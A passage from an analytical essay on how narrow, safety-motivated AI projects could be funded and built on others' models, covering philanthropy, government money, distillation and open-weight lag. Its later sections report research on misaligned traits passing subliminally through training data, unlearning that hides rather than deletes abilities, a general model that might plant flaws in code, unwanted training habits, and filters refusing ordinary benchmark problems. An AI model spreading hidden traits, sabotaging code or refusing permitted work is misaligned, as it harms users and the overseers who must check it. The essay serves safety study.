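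Safe Superintelligence also still faces pressure to sell something. Its investors have agreed to wait for a return, but they will expect one if the research works. If the research needs another tenfold increase in compute, the company will have to persuade somebody to pay for that too.

### Companies with one valuable market

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Alphabet created in 2021 after AlphaFold's success, is closer to a narrow project run as a business. In January 2024 it announced agreements under which the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis would together pay $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if the research met agreed targets. In March 2025 it raised $600 million in its first outside funding round.

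These sums are about what a narrow project might need. The drug makers were paying for possible medicines, and they limited their risk by making most of the money depend on results. Isomorphic could also point to AlphaFold and had a rich parent company. A founder with a similar system for rare and dangerous viruses would find it harder to get such deals, since there may be no patients to buy the drug until an outbreak begins.

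The team behind the ESM protein models had less support from a parent company. After leaving Meta, its members founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024. In November 2025 the team joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. This specialised group joined a philanthropic organisation even though it had attracted investors, but one case can't show how common that is.

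A safety-motivated founder is therefore most likely to get private money when the safety task and the profitable task are nearly the same. Software security may be an example. A company could sell its flaw-finding system to banks and use the income to check free software that nobody pays to protect. It would have to resist spending all its time on the banks.

### LawZero's public money

LawZero is the clearest recent case of a safety nonprofit that has raised substantial money without investors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched it in June 2025 with $30 million and 15 staff. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reports that he expected the money to last about 18 months, which implies spending roughly $20 million a year.

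That August the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant of undisclosed size to develop benchmarks and algorithms. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that the nonprofit's total funding had by then passed $35 million. Nvidia's gift of computing resources came on the same day in July 2026 as its investment in Safe Superintelligence.

Canada and Germany made the largest commitment, up to C$300 million (about US$216 million), on September 16, 2026 (LawZero, 2026). That is about six times the total LawZero had reported raising a year earlier. Spread over four years, the full amount would let LawZero spend US$54 million a year, nearly three times its original rate. But the C$300 million is a maximum, and it is uncertain how much will arrive and when.

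The sponsors wanted more than safety research. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and building AI "on Canadian terms". The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that Solomon had also said safety research has to develop alongside AI's abilities and that Canada needs its own infrastructure for it.

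National motives like these help explain why two middle-sized economies would pay for a benefit that mostly goes to other countries. They can also get jobs, data centres and some independence from American companies. But the project may have to rent compute where its sponsor wants it, even if chips are cheaper elsewhere.

LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect its work from market and government pressure. It has avoided investors, but it now relies heavily on two governments. A new minister might care less about Scientist AI, or might want it in government services sooner than the researchers think is safe. LawZero also hopes that organisations will use its system to block harmful actions by other AI agents. They could provide useful tests and perhaps income, but they would also ask for features.

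LawZero is better evidence than Safe Superintelligence of whether a strictly narrow project can raise money, since LawZero's backers don't expect a share of a future monopoly. But LawZero has a famous founder, and its goal of making AI agents in general safer is easy for governments to explain to voters. Someone who wants $200 million to study one family of viruses may find it harder to get funding.

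### Governments as funders and customers

Governments have more money for AI than they have given to safety. The Government of Canada (2025) has set aside up to C$705 million for a national supercomputing system and up to C$300 million to help pay for AI compute. It described both programmes when announcing public support for Cohere, a commercial AI company. A narrow project asking for publicly funded compute may therefore have to compete with businesses that promise exports and jobs.

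Grants specifically for alignment have been much smaller. The Government of Canada (2025) announced a joint programme with the United Kingdom that offers researchers up to C$1.8 million each, along with dedicated compute. At the nonprofit costs used earlier, the maximum grant would pay five people for a year. That could start a narrow project or test whether its task is feasible, but it could not finish a large one. The programme also offers venture capital for commercial alignment products, so even public money for safety can lead a team back to relying on customers.

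Governments can also pay for results. Suppose a government promised to buy the antiviral project's drug for $5 billion on top of the cost of making it, if the drug passed its trials. By the earlier formula, that promise is just large enough for investors to put up the $750 million. The government would pay nothing if the project failed. With a 30 percent chance of success, it would pay $1.5 billion on average, twice the cost of funding the work directly.

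A purchase promise may still make sense even though it is the more expensive option. Ministers often find it difficult to judge which team will succeed, and a purchase promise leaves that judgment to investors who lose money if they are wrong. It also gives the team a narrow goal, because only the specified drug earns the reward. It works badly when nobody can write a clear test of success. A contract for ten million doses of an antiviral that passes specified trials is workable, but a contract for an AI system that will not escape human control isn't workable with present methods of checking.

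### Donors with AI shares

The rise in AI companies' value has created donors who could pay for many narrow projects. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The company has also put shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it adds its own shares to those employees pledge to charity. The table values all three at the $83 offer price. The last two values are based on the number of shares in the fund and a TechCrunch estimate of employee giving, both reported by Canelakes.

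| Source | Value at $83 a share | When money could move | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Some shares after about 180 days, the rest by November 2027 | Not legally binding |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet | Anthropic decides |
| Employees' pledges and company matching | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Employees choose the causes |

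The $750 million antiviral project would take less than 1 percent of the founders' pledge. If they gave the money away evenly over 20 years, a project that spends $300 million a year would use about 5 percent of it. But the whole $112 billion would pay for less than three years of a frontier lab that spends $40 billion a year. The founders could easily fund a narrow project with a fixed requirement, but they could not fund a nonprofit to keep up with the companies their wealth comes from.

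Nobody knows how much money will reach AI safety. According to the listing documents, the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which the donor recommends gifts later. The law does not require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

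Anthropic says its fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, citing the effects of AI on workers as an example. Its other announced commitments include $200 million for research on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. A project that builds its own AI system would be a new kind of recipient, and might be a good one, since the company keeps commercially valuable safety research for itself.

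The value of all this giving depends on one share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private price in October 2026, and less than a month later the same pledge was worth $112 billion. At that size, every $10 fall in the share price removes about $13 billion. This is a risk for a project with a fixed requirement, and the team should ask donors to sell the shares before it signs long contracts. A project in a race has some protection, because a fall in AI shares would probably make it harder for its rivals to raise money too.

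Donors whose wealth depends on general AI may have mixed feelings about some narrow projects. An antiviral system hardly threatens Anthropic's business, but a project meant to show governments that narrow tools make general AI unnecessary might, so its founders shouldn't count on funding from Anthropic shareholders. Still, many of these shareholders chose Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and their conflict of interest mostly disappears once they sell their shares.

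Other donors are also interested in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz created, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. That averages roughly $700 million a year, so a narrow project costing $300 million a year would have taken nearly half. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount people intend to give to charity. One percent of that would be at least $370 million a year, enough to cover the same project.

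Donors often take a long time to give the money they intend to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects the sense of danger around AI to make this generation act more urgently. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, said that spending philanthropic money well is hard. A donor who suddenly has $1 billion for AI safety may not find anyone with a tested plan, a team and a laboratory ready. Founders who prepare these before spring 2027 will have an advantage over those who begin by asking for money.

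Narrow AI projects will also compete with charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare, which are preparing to approach the same donors. Some of these charities can already show what an extra $100 million would achieve. A narrow AI project usually can't do that until it has tested its method.

### When the need for products returns

Suppose a donor gives a project $1 billion. At $250 million a year, the money lasts four years, which may be long enough to meet a fixed requirement. If the project has to keep up with a rival and its budget triples every year, it spends $250 million in the first year and $750 million in the second, which uses up the donation. It then needs $2.25 billion for the third year. Whatever its founders promised at the beginning, they now face much the same choice as OpenAI's founders did in 2019.

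Narrow projects with steady costs face a milder version of this. If the antiviral project lost a donor who gave $60 million a year, a drug company might offer the same amount for help with cancer drugs. The contract would save jobs and give the team practice on real problems. But if it took up a third of the researchers' time, a three-year project would take four and a half years. The customer would also ask for more abilities, such as reading medical records or planning trials, and each addition would make the system less narrow and harder to check.

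Founders can reduce this pressure by asking for all the money, or a binding promise of it, before they start. They can also set an end point, such as a system that passes agreed tests on one family of viruses, after which the project closes or hands the work to a public laboratory. Donors may reasonably refuse to give an untested team $750 million at once, but they could commit the full sum and release it in stages, with an independent panel checking the results after each. The team would then have to show progress on the antivirals instead of growth in sales, and a donor who lost interest could not withdraw while the team was meeting its targets.

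## Building on models made by others

A project that cannot afford to create a general model may still be able to use one made by another developer, who has already paid for the pretraining, the failed experiments and the researchers who ran them. The remaining cost depends on whether the project downloads the model, trains its own model on the other model's answers, or rents access.

### Three ways to borrow

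Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A team that starts from one usually continues pretraining it on material from the team's field, fine-tunes it on examples of the task, and finishes with reinforcement learning if the team can score the results. The team avoids the cost of general pretraining but still pays for specialised data, its own training runs and the chips that run the finished system. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills the memory of 13 H100s. Renting 16 for a year costs about $315,000 at the rate used earlier, $2.25 per chip-hour.

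In distillation, the team trains its model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The team writes a large set of problems, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. DeepSeek made smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 with about 800,000 such examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Buying that many tokens at $15 per million would cost $60,000, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once would cost about $2,000.

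Distillation mainly saves the cost of human examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written from inside the AI company Zyphra, calls a model's answers vastly cheaper than those of human experts and nearly as good. But developers mostly use these answers early in training, and the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team has to pay for that stage itself, along with any laboratory measurements the task needs, since the model it distills from can't supply results that nobody has.

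A project that rents a frontier model through an API pays for each use instead of paying for training and hosting. Suppose the team designing a protein coating for air filters has a rented model examine 10,000 candidates a round, at 20,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, a round costs $3,000 and all 30 rounds cost $90,000, far less than the $27 million for staff. A security team that examines a million possible flaws a day at the same rate would pay $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year, which gives it a strong reason to run its own model.

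### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's doubts about small labs in *Keeping up with the GPTs* apply to companies that want to compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Smaller labs like these can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or learn from the leaders' models. Only invention could put them ahead, and Epoch AI expects the richer labs to invent more as well.

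AI developers do copy each other's models. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. An academic team imitated AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind published its method, and scored about 80 on a contest measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90.

Epoch AI still doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold deficit. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep improving meanwhile. Working out the method would add more time. Copying has also not spared MiniMax and Z.ai the cost of experiments. Economists have measured how much companies gain from each other's research, and the effects look too small to make up the deficit. One paper found that when other firms working on similar technology raise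 their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent.

Most of these objections are much weaker if the requirement is fixed. A three-month delay matters to a company competing with OpenAI, but hardly matters to a team with four years to design an antiviral.

The evidence for Epoch AI's guess that distillation could narrow the gap several-fold is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

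The saving is larger for a narrow ability because the student doesn't need to keep the teacher's other abilities. Epoch AI's estimate for broad ability assumes that a student keeps about 95 percent of the teacher's performance across many fields, and a small model has limited room for all of them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation are very uneven, and that a lab that has never developed training for an ability can improve enormously by distilling a little data from the leader in it.

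The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 show how uneven the losses are. Their scores come from Epoch AI, and the last column corrects for the 25 percent expected from random guessing on GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA | Share of R1's GPQA score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 80% |
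| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% | 73% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% | 52% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 19% |

The 7-billion-parameter version scores only 1.5 points lower than the 32-billion version on MATH, but 17 points lower on AIME and 13 points lower on GPQA. A team could use the 7-billion version for easier mathematics and lose very little, but if it needed broad scientific knowledge, it would find even the 32-billion version noticeably worse than R1. The 32-billion version has nearly as many active parameters as R1, but R1 can store far more knowledge because it has 671 billion parameters in total and uses a different selection of them for each token.

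All four students were Qwen2.5 models that had already been through general pretraining. Their makers therefore relied on the company that released Qwen as well as on the teacher model.

### Cursor's coding models

Composer 2, from the programming-tool company Cursor, is the best-documented recent case of a specialised model built on another developer's base model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared open-weight models on coding knowledge and on the company's own code, and chose Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the model's pretraining on mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then used reinforcement learning in simulations of the environment where its customers work.

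| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 roughly matched the general frontier models of early 2026 at coding, at a lower running cost. Its largest gain over its base model, Kimi K2.5, is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, so the benchmark favours a model trained for the same setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot's own test of Kimi K2.5 gave 73.0, which would mean Composer 2 barely improved on it. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot reported 50.8, which still leaves a gain of about 11 points. The next version, Composer 2.5, came third on an outside ranking of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

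Cursor did not publish the cost of training Composer 2, but it can be estimated from the company's statements about compute. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5's training at 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or about $15 million at $2.25 a chip-hour and 25 percent utilisation. Cursor's three-quarters would then have cost about $44 million. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's share rose to 85 percent for Composer 2.5, which implies a cost of about $83 million. The true figures could be higher because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, though Cursor's newer chips would lower them.

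The $15 million also understates what Cursor saved. If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of research compute, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, a lab starting from nothing might spend $65 million to $150 million to produce a model like Kimi K2.5. Despite these savings, Cursor still spent several times the cost of the base model's final run. A project with $25 million could afford a much smaller adaptation of the same base model, but not one on Cursor's scale.

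Cursor has since moved away from building on other companies' models. In May 2026 it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that SpaceX has bought the company behind Cursor and that the new model should also work beyond coding. Cursor's customers are programmers who can switch to OpenAI or Anthropic at any time, so it has to keep up with each new release. Its history suggests that a specialist can reach the frontier in one field for a while by building on others' models, but that staying there is expensive. Cursor is also a second example, after OpenAI, of commercial success leading a company towards a broader system.

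### How far open-weight models lag

The lag between open-weight and closed models is usually measured as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the lag at 93 days on December 3, 2026, when the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures are based on one index of general ability, and other tests give longer lags.

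| Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka's index, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka's index, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's broad index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

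The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the furniture figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the last two rows from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks. Private tests are probably the better guide for a narrow project, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and the project's own task will not be one of those. Epoch AI says its four-month figure would be six months if an open-weight model had to beat the earlier closed one outright instead of coming statistically close.

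All these figures may understate the lag because labs do not always release their best models. Still, even ten months is short compared with the four years of the antiviral project. If a closed model is good enough for the task today, the team can expect a downloadable one that is good enough within a year, as long as companies keep releasing downloadable models.

In software security, attackers can download the same open models as defenders. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for security work, to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who builds on GLM-5.3 therefore has no better a model than attackers with little money, and is half a year behind any who can get around the safeguards on a closed model.

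A finished system can lag the frontier by less than the base model it was built on. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, and by late March Cursor had built a model on it that beat Claude Opus 4.6 on two of its three tests. Adapting a model to a task less like its original training would take longer, and the base model would fall further behind the frontier in the meantime.

### Access and its conditions

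The leading labs' terms of use generally forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models. An antiviral system hardly competes with ChatGPT, so its founder might well get written permission. Permission would be harder to get for a model that finds software flaws, because the labs sell that service themselves.

Labs now enforce these rules much more actively. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by October, new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI has concentrated on hiding its models' step-by-step reasoning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*,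 reports that OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning in 54 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, so a project that sees only summaries has weaker training data.

Some of these defences could hurt honest customers. A September 2026 advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A nonprofit that sends a million unusual questions from a new account could look like a distiller, and would then unknowingly train its system on faulty data. O’Shei objects to hidden reasoning on different grounds, because a model's reasoning often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. A safety-motivated project that rents a model with hidden reasoning is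 therefore less able to check it.

Open-weight teachers avoid most of this. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines pretrained its own model, Inkling, then legally used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor's use of the same model was also authorised. But the American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi models on the outputs of American ones, so a project that depends on government money might have to explain why it built on Kimi models. The supply of open-weight models could also shrink for political reasons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

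A project that rents a model depends more on the supplier than one that downloads a model. The supplier can raise prices, retire the model, keep the next one for selected customers or enter the project's field itself. It can also block requests, as OpenAI's safety filters did on five ordinary benchmark problems when Cursor tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench. A team that studies dangerous viruses or software attacks would be refused far more often, and would need special approval from the lab.

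It is less clear whether a model distilled from another must remain weaker than the original. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation do not reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always so, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.1. A model trained only to imitate another would probably remain weaker than it. Further training on its own attempts removes that limit, so a project with a good way to score performance on its task can hope to surpass the model it copied.

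### A general model inside a narrow project

Building on a general base model also creates a problem for a founder who chose a narrow system for safety. The base model has learned a great deal about people, programming, persuasion and other things the task doesn't need. Fine-tuning it on proteins changes what it usually does but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so Hubinger's safety argument for STEM AI no longer applies.

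Training on a narrow task can also produce unwanted behaviour. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and added penalties to correct them. The habits were harmless, but they appeared even though every training task was about software. A more capable base model could develop worse habits that are harder to detect.

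How much the founder loses by borrowing a model depends on why the project was supposed to be safe. Aguirre's Tool AI is safe mainly because it has little autonomy, and a team can still restrict what a borrowed model may do. For example, the team could accept only protein sequences as output, give the model no internet access and have people approve each experiment. These limits have to hold even if the model understands them, whereas STEM AI was meant to lack that understanding.

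One reply is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked that knowledge, did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects, and resisted up to 300 million tokens of training meant to restore it. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt. This is good evidence that filtering works for a well-defined topic. But information about people is far harder to separate from other text, and an antiviral project needs much of the virology that a biosecurity filter would remove.

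Data filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it is little help to a project that starts from someone else's model. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. A team usually can't find out what data its base model was trained on, let alone remove any of it. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium, which released its model's data and training code as well as the weights. A project could filter that data and train a new model on it, but it would then pay for the pretraining it had hoped to avoid.

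Removing abilities from a finished model would keep more of the saving, but the usual methods are weak. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that earlier safeguards added after pretraining rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, which suggests that they hide an ability rather than delete it. The project's own later training might accidentally restore the ability.

A more thorough method combines removal with distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed an ability in a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy on its outputs. The copy learned what the first model could still do, and the suppressed ability became much harder to restore. In their tests on small models, this was about as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much compute. A project that followed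 this method would therefore lose most of the compute savings from starting with someone else's model. The small versions of DeepSeek-R1 suggest that another method may need less compute, since the smallest lost most of its ability in science but kept most of its ability in mathematics. However, a low score on GPQA, a science benchmark, is not evidence that a model is unable to deceive people.

For many projects, the most promising approach is to use the general model only while building the system. The general model can write the training software, suggest designs and analyse failed runs, while the system itself is trained only on measurements. A protein model built this way contains none of the general model's parameters and is not trained on any human text. The team still has to review the code, because a general model with harmful goals could plant a flaw in it.

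Using the general model to produce training data risks passing on its traits, even when the data seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers picked up the same preference, even after the researchers had removed every visible reference to it. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, and traits could also pass through code and written reasoning. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. A team that fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 on data from another copy of Kimi K2.5 should therefore worry that its model will inherit the other copy's faults. A protein model with its own design, trained from random parameters, is probably much safer from this, although it can still learn ordinary mistakes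 in the data.

This approach suits tasks that a specialised model can do on its own once it is built. The antiviral team could rent a frontier model for a year to write and debug its software, then cancel the subscription before its own system designed any drugs. A security team that needs general reasoning about every new flaw would have to keep the general model running inside the finished system.
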